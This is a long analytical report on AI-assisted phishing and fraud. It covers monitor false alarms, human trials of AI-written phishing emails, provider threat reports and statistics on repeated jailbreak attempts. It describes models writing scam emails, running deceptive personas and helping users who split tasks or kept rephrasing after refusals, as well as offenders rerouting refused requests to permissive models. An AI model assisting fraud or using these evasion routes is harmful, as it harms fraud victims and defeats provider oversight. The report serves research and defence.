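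Detecting split tasks depends on knowing which requests belong together. Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can reliably stop split tasks while rarely blocking legitimate requests if attackers can keep trying and can send requests that the service cannot link to one user. This limits what a provider can achieve through better software alone. They suggest identifying users more reliably, imposing a cost for each new identity, or controlling how people use the answers. Identity checks would inconvenience every honest user and give the provider more personal data to protect. A cost for new accounts is easier to accept, but a fraudster who expects to make thousands from one finance manager would pay it.

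Providers are moving towards monitoring more context, as OpenAI has done for high-risk users of Astra. Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI hasn't said whether it monitors for phishing in the same way.

### One hundred requests in a million

Even a good filter flags mostly legitimate requests when malicious ones are rare. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests for help with an email, and 100 of them are malicious. If its filter catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones, it would flag 90 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

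| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, or under 1%. A person spending two minutes on each flag would need about 336 hours to review them all. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one in 11,000 legitimate requests.

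The true share of malicious requests is unknown and may be higher or lower than one in 10,000. The effect is easy to miss in published results because test sets contain far more phishing than real traffic. About half the requests in *GuardPhish* are phishing, and on a set like that, about 99% of the same imaginary filter's flags would be correct. Pramod and colleagues point out that misuse is rarer in reality than in benchmarks, so they report how much a monitor catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. Their limit of 10% would still mean about 100,000 wrong flags in the example. Sun and colleagues allow false blocks on at most 0.5% of ordinary background requests, which would mean about 5,000 false blocks.

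A filter whose flags are mostly wrong can still be useful, depending on what the provider does with them. If the model asks a question or adds a warning, 9,999 honest users are slightly annoyed and the 90 fraudsters may or may not be deterred. If the model refuses, one honest user in a hundred has to write their own email. Banning accounts on the same evidence would be indefensible, because more than 99% of the bans would fall on honest users.

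How many false alarms are worth accepting also depends on how much harm a missed request could do. Anthropic deliberately has Fable 5's cyber filters block some harmless requests, with a wider "safety margin" than for earlier models. A company can justify that when a single miss might help someone attack a power grid. One more phishing email does much less damage, so the same company would presumably accept fewer false alarms to prevent it.

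Combining flags by account helps a lot when an attacker sends many requests. Suppose the million requests come from 20,000 accounts with 50 requests each, and two of those accounts sent all 100 malicious ones. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least five flags, both phishing accounts would almost certainly qualify, with about 45 flags each. Only about three honest accounts would qualify by chance, assuming the filter's errors were independent. Two out of five investigations would then find a phisher, compared with fewer than one in a hundred flags before.

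In practice, a filter's errors aren't independent. If it mistakes one of a recruiter's messages for phishing, it will probably flag many others, because the recruiter writes similar messages all day. More than three honest accounts would therefore be under investigation, most of them belonging to people whose jobs involve writing to strangers.

Counting flags doesn't help against an attacker who targets only the finance manager. That attacker needs one profile and one email, and might use the account for nothing else. The provider would then have at most two requests to judge, and a supplier could have sent both.

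## Trials of AI-written phishing emails on people

When a guardrail fails and a model writes a phishing email, the harm depends on whether the recipient believes it. Trials on people test this with harmless links, which helps in judging how much each failure matters. The trials don't measure how often guardrails fail, because the researchers used emails that models had already written.

### 101 volunteers around universities

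Heiding and colleagues randomly divided 101 volunteers into four groups. One group received text adapted from ordinary spam, and another received an email written by human phishing experts. The third received emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from the research agent's profiles, and the fourth received similar emails that the researchers could edit before sending. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

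| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 26 | 3 | 12% |
| Human experts | 24 | 13 | 54% |
| AI | 26 | 14 | 54% |
| AI with human edits | 25 | 14 | 56% |

The AI emails clearly did better than the spam. The groups were small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 36% to 71% for the AI emails and 4% to 29% for the spam. The comparison with human experts is much less certain, since the AI emails could have been more than 25 percentage points better or worse than the experts' emails.

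The experts also wrote a single email that would suit academics in almost any field and sent it to their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The trial therefore didn't compare the AI with a human who had researched each target. A formatting mistake also turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 copies of the experts' email. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. That difference could easily be chance, but if the mistake attracted clicks, the experts' click rate would have been below 54% without it.

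The spam was hardly personalised, so it's unclear from its low rate how much of the AI's advantage came from facts about the recipient. The experts got the same result as the AI with very few such facts, so a story that suits the audience may be enough. Still, about 40% of recipients in the AI groups who explained their reaction said personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

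The volunteers expected emails based on the details they gave at sign-up, so a message about their work was less surprising than it would be to most people. Ordinary phishing emails can also get high click rates at universities without AI. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), 741 of 1,350 students (55%) clicked on them, with rates from 42% to 78% across the three emails. The gap between the AI emails and the spam is therefore better evidence of what the AI added than the 54% figure is.

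That gap might be wider in practice. During pilot tests, email filters blocked some of the spam, so the researchers toned down the text until it got through. The filters blocked none of the AI-written emails.

The click rates date from 2024, when an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, reported them.

### 108 older volunteers

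Heiding and Lermen tested phishing emails written by chatbots whose guardrails had failed. They sent one to three emails to each of 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve people clicked, or 11% of the volunteers (95% confidence interval roughly 6% to 18%). Dividing those 12 by the 268 emails sent gives 4.5%.

Meta AI wrote one email that deceived recipients into clicking, in response to a request that openly stated the aim of scamming people for money. Such a request is the easiest kind for a guardrail to catch, but Meta AI neither refused nor added a warning.

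The trial is good evidence that chatbots can write emails that deceive some older people. But it had no comparison group that received spam or human-written phishing, so it doesn't show that these emails work better than the ones fraudsters already send. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual.

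Meta's models got 8 clicks from 91 emails, Grok got 3 from 83, Claude got 1 from 22, DeepSeek got none from 40, and GPT got none from 33. (These counts add up to 269 emails, one more than the reported total.) The samples are too small to rank the models, because a model with no clicks from 40 emails could still have a true click rate of about 9%, the rate observed for Meta's models. Reporters also chose only nine different emails for the trial, so a developer's result may depend more on the subject of one or two messages than on how well its model writes.

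A model's willingness to write phishing emails is also separate from its skill at writing them. In the same researchers' prompt test, Claude was one of the two models that complied least, but one of its few emails still got a click.

### 7,741 university staff

Czybik and colleagues ran a far larger trial at TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its compulsory phishing training. They started with only staff email addresses. Where a web search found public information about a person, small open-weight models usually turned it into a profile and a personalised email. A senior security researcher did the same by hand for 100 people, with five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write each email.

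Other staff received one of two generic emails, one written by GPT-4o and the other by a person. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails.

| Email | Staff with public information | Staff without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised, AI-written | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | Not sent |
| Personalised, human-written | 24 of 99 (24.2%) | Not sent |
| Generic, AI-written | 18 of 264 (6.8%) | 47 of 1,471 (3.2%) |
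| Generic, human-written | 14 of 283 (4.9%) | 65 of 1,635 (4.0%) |

Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9% to 10.0% (the 10.0% is a share of emails sent, not delivered). But most people who received a generic email had no public information online, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how often they read email. Among staff who did have public information online, the two generic emails together got 32 clicks from 547 deliveries, or 5.9%. On this fairer comparison, personalisation still had a large effect, raising clicks by a factor of about 1.8, and chance is very unlikely to explain it.

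Some of this effect may come from the emails' topics. The personalised emails were mostly about academic events and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a staff survey. Staff had seen similar password emails in earlier training.

Longer profiles of the recipients didn't make the AI's emails more effective. The click rate was 12.7% for people with the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle group and 6.3% for those with the longest. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more and used fewer specific details from them, which made the emails less personal. People with a large public presence may also be warier, although their response to generic emails was not clearly different from other people's. A stronger model might make better use of a long profile, so this result should only slightly reassure people whose work is public.

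The trial probably understates the danger in some respects. The university warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, and the models were small. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles. On the other hand, the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through. That may not have mattered much, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

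### Trials in other workplaces

Two other trials used AI-written emails that were not tailored to individuals. Weinz, Zannone and colleagues tested ordinary, QR-code and AI-written phishing on employees of three organisations in *The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (2025). Czybik and colleagues put the number of participants at 36,699. They report that click rates exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and that the AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones.

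*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails that seem to come from inside the recipient's organisation, in this case a university. Of 684 people who received an AI-written email, 87 clicked (12.7%). The AI-written emails were about as effective as human-written ones overall, and more effective on one of the three topics.

### Ratings of suspicion and stated intentions

Sending strangers deceptive emails about their colleagues or private lives would be hard to justify, so some researchers ask people to judge such emails instead. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, surveyed 180 working adults in the United States. Each participant supplied details about their job, and GPT-4o wrote them eight emails using increasing amounts of this information. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and chose whether they would open the link,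 investigate, delete the email or report it.

| Information given to the model | Would open the link | Average convincingness, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% | 56.6 |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% | 59.5 |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% | 60.7 |
| Also a colleague's name and a shared project | 43.0% | 64.3 |

Only the last level clearly increased the intention to click compared with the first. Of 329 comments about the personal details, 109 were negative, often because the email was wrong about the person's job or too vague. The participants had supplied the facts themselves, so an attacker who relies on web searches would probably make more of these mistakes.

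Personalisation also affected the responses of people who wouldn't click. Among these responses, the share who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personalisation to 28% at the highest, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. Click counts don't measure this shift, which matters because reporting an email can protect the recipient's colleagues, while deleting it protects only the recipient.

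Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues showed 70 people screenshots of emails and asked them to rate how suspicious each one was, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They did not measure whether people intended to click. One group saw AI-written spear-phishing emails, the other saw real phishing emails that people had reported, and both saw harmless office emails. The AI-written emails averaged 2.75 and the real phishing emails 4.44. The harmless emails averaged 3.11 in the first group and 2.83 in the second.

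The AI-written emails seemed slightly less suspicious than genuine office correspondence, but the comparison favoured the AI in two ways. The real phishing came from a collection of emails already recognised as phishing, which leaves out the most convincing ones. The harmless emails came from Enron, and a stranger's office email from decades ago may look odd out of context.

The raters were also not the people whose Instagram posts the models had used, so they could tell that an email looked personal but not whether its details were true. A real target could spot an invented friend or event, but might also find an accurate detail far more persuasive than a stranger would.

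Neither of these studies can predict a click rate. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), a security warning reduced clicks on a deceptive email less in a realistic test than in a role-playing one. People who are asked to judge an email pay it more attention than they would during a working day.

### AI and human writers

The evidence that personalisation raises clicks is fairly strong, because the staff trial compared similar people and the survey results agree with it. The evidence that AI writes better phishing emails than people do is weak. In the staff trial, the human's personalised emails got more than twice the click rate of the AI's. Czybik and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Heiding and others, with 112 participants, in which click rates reached 79% for emails written by people and 44% for those written by GPT-4.

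Models have improved since then. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI-written emails from 2024 needed no changes, up from 25% in 2023. In their trial, human edits did not measurably increase clicks. All the models in these trials are from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well match a skilled human who researches each target. None of the trials tested that.

Nobody knows how many clicks an attacker loses when a hosted model refuses and they have to use an open-weight model instead. The 54% for Claude and the 10.4% for small open-weight models come from different people in different circumstances, so comparing them reveals little about the models. A fair test would require sending emails from a strong hosted model and a downloadable one to similar people.

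### The cost of a click

AI has a much clearer advantage in cost and speed. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 to produce 4,010 personalised emails, or three cents and 45 seconds each. The security researcher needed seven minutes per email. At the click rates in their trial, the AI emails cost about 29 cents per click, while the researcher's emails took about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The researcher's emails got clicks more often, but few attackers could write thousands of them by hand.

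Heiding and colleagues estimated what this means for a fraudster's income. In simplified form, their expected profit from one email is

*profit = m × p × q − c*

where *m* is the money gained from a successful fraud, *p* the chance of a click, *q* the chance that a click leads to payment, and *c* the cost of the email, including the fraudster's time. They set *m* at $136, based on industry estimates. With *p* at 54% and their middle value for *q*, 2.35%, an email brings in about $1.72 on average.

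The researchers assumed that an AI-written email takes one minute of human time, so a fraudster could send 60 an hour and take in about $103. Subtracting $3 in running costs and the $34.55 the fraudster could have earned in that hour at an average American job leaves a profit of about $66. They assumed that an expert takes 30 minutes to write an email. Two emails an hour bring in about $3.50, so the expert would make about $31 an hour less than in an average job.

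The second calculation is unfair to the human experts because it counts half an hour of work for every recipient, even though their 54% click rate came from one email sent to the whole group. If they spent half an hour on one email and sent it to 24 people, the same formula would give a profit of about $48 an hour. Heiding and colleagues reasonably point out that a shared email wouldn't work on a larger and more varied audience. AI's cost advantage is therefore greatest when every target needs a different message, as in large-scale spear phishing.

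Building an automated tool also costs money, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120. They estimated that a fraudster would need between 2,832 and 45,860 targets to recover this, depending on *q*. An attacker who only wants to deceive one charity's finance manager has no reason to build such a tool and can ask a chatbot instead. Refusals in ordinary chat products therefore matter most for attackers with few targets. These attackers save the least money by using AI, but they may get a better email than they could write themselves.

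### From a click to a loss

The least well-supported number in that calculation is *q*. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link leads to a loss, so they borrowed figures from marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. The rate for phishing could be higher, because the person has already believed a false story, or lower, because they might realise the mistake on seeing the next page.

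*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* also measured how many people entered data after clicking. Of the 87 who clicked on an AI-written email, 35 (40%) did so, or 5.1% of everyone who received one. That is far more than the marketing figures, but people who enter data don't necessarily lose anything. A stolen password may be useless if the account also requires a code from the owner's phone, which is one reason Czybik and colleagues recommend such checks for all critical services. Banks can also block fraudulent payments. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial told them that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

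Losses also vary enormously. The $136 is an average for typical consumer fraud, but Heiding and colleagues note that a successful attack on a company's payments can bring in millions. An organisation with a low click rate can still lose a lot of money if one of the people who click can approve large transfers.

Click rates can also miss a fraud. An email that gives a finance manager new bank details for a supplier needs no link, because she can make the payment through her own bank. In these trials, someone who acted on such an email without clicking anything would count as not deceived.

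## Phishing and fraud that providers have found in use

The volunteers in these trials lost nothing, so evidence about real fraud comes mostly from threat reports, in which AI companies and security teams describe misuse they have detected. Much of that fraud happens on messaging apps and social media, but the offenders want the same things from a model as someone writing a phishing email: an invented identity, a persuasive story and knowledge of the target.

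### Scammers and spies

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two scams that very likely originated in Cambodia and a group, probably in China, that drafted tailored emails to Americans. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes another Cambodian network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers the period since December 2025. Its cases include a network of deceptive dating apps, a Russian espionage campaign and an Iranian phishing portal.

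| Operation | Model | What the model did | Refusals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake dating agency | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Wrote adverts and messages, translated, kept records on victims | None |
| Fake law firms | ChatGPT | Translated and wrote messages, made false credentials | None |
| Fake consultancy | ChatGPT | Looked up people and offices, drafted tailored emails | None |
| Romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams | ChatGPT | Supported false personas, wrote messages, made forged documents | None |
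| Dating apps | Claude | Helped build the apps and ran more than 4,700 false personas | Virtually none in sampled chats |
| Russian espionage | Claude | Gathered target lists and ran much of the phishing | None |
| Iranian phishing portal | Claude | Built and tested fake login pages and malware | Nine in ten openly malicious requests |

OpenAI banned the accounts in all four of its cases, and Anthropic says it disrupted every operation it describes. OpenAI began investigating the network described in its July report after receiving a lead from WhatsApp. Neither company explains how it first noticed the other operations in the table.

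Some of the scammers barely hid what they were doing. A few users connected with the fake dating agency asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". ChatGPT also generated daily reports that listed the final payment the scammers hoped to take from each target. Hidden intent can hardly explain why the model wrote these reports. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar requests the model declined.

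The fake law firms offered to recover money that people had lost to fraud, then charged them fees. They most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from targets. A model that often refused to translate private messages would inconvenience many honest people, although a demand that a fraud victim pay a fee in advance is a reasonable warning sign.

In the dating-app case, the individual conversations gave the model less evidence of fraud. The operator's standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion chatbot, but the operator deceived customers by telling them that the profiles belonged to real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when a user disclosed a serious illness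 or acute distress. Those few replies are failures of the model's training, but in most of the others it had little chance of detecting the fraud.

### Research on real targets

The fake consultancy is the closest of OpenAI's cases to spear phishing. Its users had ChatGPT write messages offering paid consulting work to state-level US officials and policy analysts. They also asked for information about particular Americans, including Voice of America presenters, and ChatGPT answered from public sources. Once, they uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and asked for an email based on that person's background.

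OpenAI suspects that a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit people, but says some of the requests resembled ordinary recruiting. It could not establish whether anyone sent the emails. The case fits the experiments in which models did not refuse to research people, and these users probably had a harmful purpose.

Google's threat team has found hacker groups using Gemini for similar research. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that one group looked for email addresses and account details as the first step in a targeted phishing campaign in Ukraine and elsewhere, and that another collected information on individuals in Pakistan. Security Affairs' *Google* describes a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters and used Gemini to profile valuable targets at security and defence companies. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February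 2026) says attackers had become more productive at reconnaissance and social engineering by the end of 2025.

Claude has done this work on a larger scale. An Iran-linked user built an automated tool with it and profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The Russian espionage group used Claude to gather public information for target lists, and automated sending phishing emails and monitoring the results. Its operators stepped in mainly to adjust the process. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among the targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

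In 2024, Heiding and colleagues built a research tool that did much the same to volunteers. The Russian case shows that capable attackers now use such automation against real targets, but it is weak evidence about ordinary criminals, who have less skill and money.

### When the model refused

The Iranian portal is the only fraud or phishing case in the table with a refusal rate. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into innocent-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Until recently, most evidence that task splitting works came from experiments, but this case involves a real offender.

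If Anthropic means that Claude refused nine of exactly ten requests, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Claude refused most of the open requests, but the user still got a phishing portal. Anthropic says that this user used Claude to build and test the tools, not to run live attacks, so the case doesn't show how many people the portal deceived.

Persistence also worked in a surveillance case. Claude refused to produce a report for a Chinese security body, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. In a related case, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. Claude refused two Iranian surveillance units when they asked openly for profiles of people, but helped them with much of the software they needed for profiling. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform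 uniformly" in the Chinese cases.

Harm can also occur after a model refuses to help. ChatGPT declined to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI learned about the wider operation partly because the user returned with these reports.

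Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) reports that Anthropic blocked people who had tried to draft tailored phishing emails and to get past its safeguards by prompting repeatedly. In an August 2025 report, Anthropic called its measures "generally effective", but also described a romance-scam bot powered by AI models and a criminal who used AI to profile victims. Outsiders can't check that judgement without knowing how many attempts failed.

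### ChatGPT in the scam compounds

Reuters interviewed three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia and who said they routinely used ChatGPT there. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) contains the fullest account, from Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan. He said he was promised a job in Bangkok but was abducted and spent about four months in KK Park, a guarded complex on the Myanmar-Thailand border.

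Okindo worked in a room with hundreds of others, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT. He found American estate agents through their online adverts and posed as a rich investor to get them to deposit money in a fake cryptocurrency scheme. ChatGPT helped him sound like a Texas rancher or an Alabama soybean farmer. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or a local housing market, he copied the question into the chatbot and used its answer.

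Few of those questions would give a model a reason to refuse. The conversation as a whole was fraudulent, and it took place on another company's service.

The two other men were Burmese and asked for anonymity. One, who had worked on romance scams in 2022, said ChatGPT let him charm dozens of targets at once with poems and flirtatious messages, and that these made victims trust the scammers more.

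Insurance Journal notes that Reuters couldn't verify all of Okindo's story. An anti-trafficking group confirmed that he was among the Kenyans freed from the compounds, and about a dozen other forced labourers had given Reuters broadly similar accounts. His claim that ChatGPT was the scammers' most-used AI tool is credible for the room he worked in but is weak evidence about the industry. OpenAI pointed to its safeguards but would not comment further on his account.

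Okindo said the bosses beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons. Workers under that threat have a strong reason to try again after a refusal, however discouraging the wording. In OpenAI's July case, users also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention. The person typing a fraudulent request may therefore also be a victim, which makes warnings about the consequences of fraud an even weaker deterrent.

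### What a ban achieves

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says its investigators look for patterns in an offender's behaviour instead of judging isolated exchanges. They also trade leads with other companies. Sharing leads helped with the dating apps, whose operator used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for images and for suggesting replies to paid human workers. Anthropic passed its findings to those companies because a ban on Claude alone would have left the other models available.

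Banned users sometimes return. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operators of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to its models for biology, but they were back within days. The platform's developer also changed it to send requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. Most email fraudsters would need less technical skill than these operators had, because one new account is enough to write a few emails.

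Offenders can also use someone else's account, which makes their activity appear to the provider to come from the legitimate owner. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The dating-app operator used resellers and many throwaway accounts, so Anthropic often caught those accounts through general checks for account abuse, without needing to detect the fraud itself.

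A ban also doesn't stop an offender from using what they have already copied, such as a finished phishing email. In another case, Anthropic banned a consultant who had built a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, but the platform ran on local models and kept running.

### Other tools open to offenders

Offenders whose requests are refused by one company's model can download an open-weight model instead, and both *GuardPhish* and the trial on university staff showed that small open-weight models can write usable phishing emails. According to OpenAI, the Chinese operation against critics already used locally run models, especially Chinese ones, alongside ChatGPT.

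Criminals also sell AI tools to each other. Google says this market has made it easier for attackers with little skill or money to get started, and that nobody can directly prevent criminals from developing their own tools. In 2025, Anthropic found a similar service for dating scams, which generated messages for other scammers through a Telegram bot. Such a service may run on a mainstream model, in which case the model's developer can still cut it off.

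Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. An offender driven away from a reputable service may therefore get a worse model and lose money to another criminal. Nobody has measured how many offenders give up after this happens.

Scripts are the oldest alternative to chatbots. Okindo's bosses gave him one that set out each day of a week-long scam, including when to mention property and when to mention cryptocurrency, and he used ChatGPT for whatever it didn't cover. Romance scams worked long before chatbots existed. OpenAI thinks that how scammers reach people, such as through targeted adverts, plays a significant part in their success whatever they use AI for. As an AI company, OpenAI has an interest in this view, but it fits the trial in which one email by human experts did as well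 as emails that AI wrote individually for each recipient.

A model helps offenders most when they write in a second language, keep up a long conversation, or write a message about one person's work, because a prepared script is not enough for these tasks. Refusals would therefore hinder spear phishing more than mass mailings, if the model could recognise the requests.

### How much phishing is written with AI

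There are no known independent figures for the volume of phishing in 2026, the losses it caused or the share of it written with AI. The available numbers are older or come from companies that sell security products.

Reuters cites FBI data showing that Americans aged 60 and over lost at least $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, and that their phishing complaints rose more than eightfold in a year. The loss figure covers many kinds of online fraud, and the number of complaints depends on how many victims report fraud and how officials classify the reports. The rise in complaints is too steep to attribute to better-written emails without other evidence.

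A fraud chief at the North American bank BMO told Reuters that the bank was blocking between 150,000 and 200,000 phishing emails to its staff each month. He said he was convinced that criminals were using AI, but the count alone doesn't show that.

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) describes an automated campaign of business email compromise, in which fraudsters impersonate a colleague or supplier to obtain money or information. It reached more than 67,000 users at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Bulk-mailing software could send messages that fast before language models existed, so the speed alone doesn't show that AI wrote them.

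It is hard to measure directly what share of phishing emails are AI-written, because the finished text doesn't reliably show how it was written. A fraudster may write a draft and have a model translate it, or reuse a model's email as a template for months. Researchers would first have to decide which of these count as AI-written. They would also have only the emails that filters caught or recipients reported, which leaves out the most convincing ones.

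Automatic detectors of AI text add another source of error. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written emails and labels 30% of all phishing emails as AI-written. If it wrongly flags 5% of human-written emails, the true share is about 29%. If it wrongly flags 20%, the true share is about 14%. Readers can learn little about the true share from the 30% figure if the vendor doesn't publish the error rates. Vendors that sell protection against AI-written phishing also benefit from a high number.

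Companies also disagree about the trend. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) says most malicious use of AI consists of producing text, code or media, including phishing messages. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a shift towards using AI on an industrial scale in attacks. But *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of 832 accounts in Anthropic's data had used AI to write malware, while use for improving phishing messages had fallen by 8.6%.

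Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, suggests that attackers have moved on to more significant uses. Phishers might equally have switched to other models or become harder to detect, or Anthropic's investigators might have concentrated on malware. The firm points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models. Google has a wider view because it also draws on investigations by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Those investigations, however, cover organisations that called for help after an attack.

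### Failed guardrails and caught offenders

In nearly every case in these reports, a model helped with something it should not have, sometimes for a user who had made the fraud almost explicit. But the reports don't show how often guardrails fail, because they rarely include people who gave up after a refusal. Anthropic also says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, so they probably over-represent skilled and persistent offenders.

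The reports may also show that monitoring catches what refusals miss. The dating apps are good evidence that it can, since nothing in a typical conversation would have shown that customers thought they were talking to people. But reports of detected cases include only monitoring's successes. The accounts from the scam compounds are a useful check because they don't depend on a provider detecting anything. Okindo described many people in one room using ChatGPT for fraud over several months. Either OpenAI did not detect them, or its bans did not keep them out for long. His own part ended when Thailand cut off the compound's electricity and his captors had to release some of the workers.

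The published cases don't show how well refusals or investigations work. Suppose 10,000 fraudsters try a chatbot in a year. If refusals stop 90% of them and investigators catch 5% of the rest, the provider has 50 cases to report. It also has 50 if refusals stop only half and investigators catch 1% of the rest. In both situations, every case involves a chatbot that failed to refuse and a fraudster who was caught, but five times as many fraudsters get help in the second.

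The companies choose which cases to publish and have an interest in looking vigilant. Their reports still include damaging admissions, such as Claude's continued replies to distressed users. The reports are most useful as evidence of what offenders want from models and which requests get through. To show how well the safeguards work, providers would need to publish how long banned accounts had been active, how many of their requests the model had refused, and how many of their owners returned after the ban.

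## What a failure rate does and does not tell us

A published failure rate usually gives the chance that a model helps with one harmful request, but a fraudster can send many. If each request succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of harmful requests in the claude.ai app. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 38%. On the API it failed on 5.33%, which gives a 42% chance in ten attempts. Both rates average over many kinds of harm, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates for phishing.

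Studies that allow different numbers of attempts can't be compared directly. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one method of attacking a model and 31% for another. The first method had 392 attempts at each request, while the second had one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 attempts will succeed in 98% of cases.

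They also sent 160 unaltered requests to an old model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with a setting that makes replies vary a lot. At least one reply complied for 83% of the requests. This was close to the 88% that an earlier study, using a different grader, reported for the best of 17 more elaborate methods.

### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some wordings work much better than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a version of the formula in which each request has its own probability:

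*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)*

Suppose a fraudster has ten wordings of a request for a phishing email. Nine succeed 1% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time, so the average is 5.9%. If every attempt had that average chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once 46% of the time. A fraudster who picks one wording at random and sends it ten times succeeds at least once only 19% of the time, because they have probably picked a poor one. A fraudster who tries each wording once succeeds at least once 54% of the time. When failures cluster on a few wordings, a model is safer than its average suggests against people who resend the same request, and less safe against people who rephrase it.

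In practice, failures cluster on certain prompts. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, sent about 225 prompts to four models three times each. All three replies were safe in 81.7% of the combinations of prompt and model, while several prompts failed every time. Three tries often miss prompts that fail occasionally, since a prompt that fails 10% of the time has a 73% chance of passing all three. For most prompts, Broadwater's estimates settled only after 20 to 50 samples. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times underestimates risk. It does underestimate how many prompts can fail, but it doesn't bias the average failure rate.

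Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let *p* vary from request to request. For large *n*, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then roughly

*1 − C × n⁻ᵃ*

where *C* and *a* describe how the probabilities are spread. A small *a* means that many requests almost never work, so further attempts add little. In one pattern that they simulate, a single attempt succeeds 9.1% of the time on average. After 100 attempts, 74% of requests would have succeeded, whereas the simple formula gives almost 100%. Their method used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, and was wrong by less than two percentage points on average.

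Their results also cast doubt on rankings based on one attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack method had a lower success rate than another after one attempt but a higher one after fifteen. The ranking of two models could reverse in the same way, so the model that refuses more single requests may not be the safer one against a user who keeps trying.

Attackers also learn from refusals, which raises *p* as they go on, as it did when Reuters reporters added an excuse. Bans work in the other direction by limiting the number of attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 study of automated graders, left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often got accounts suspended. If a failed attempt has probability *s* of being the last, a fraudster who otherwise keeps going succeeds with probability

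*p / (p + s(1 − p))*

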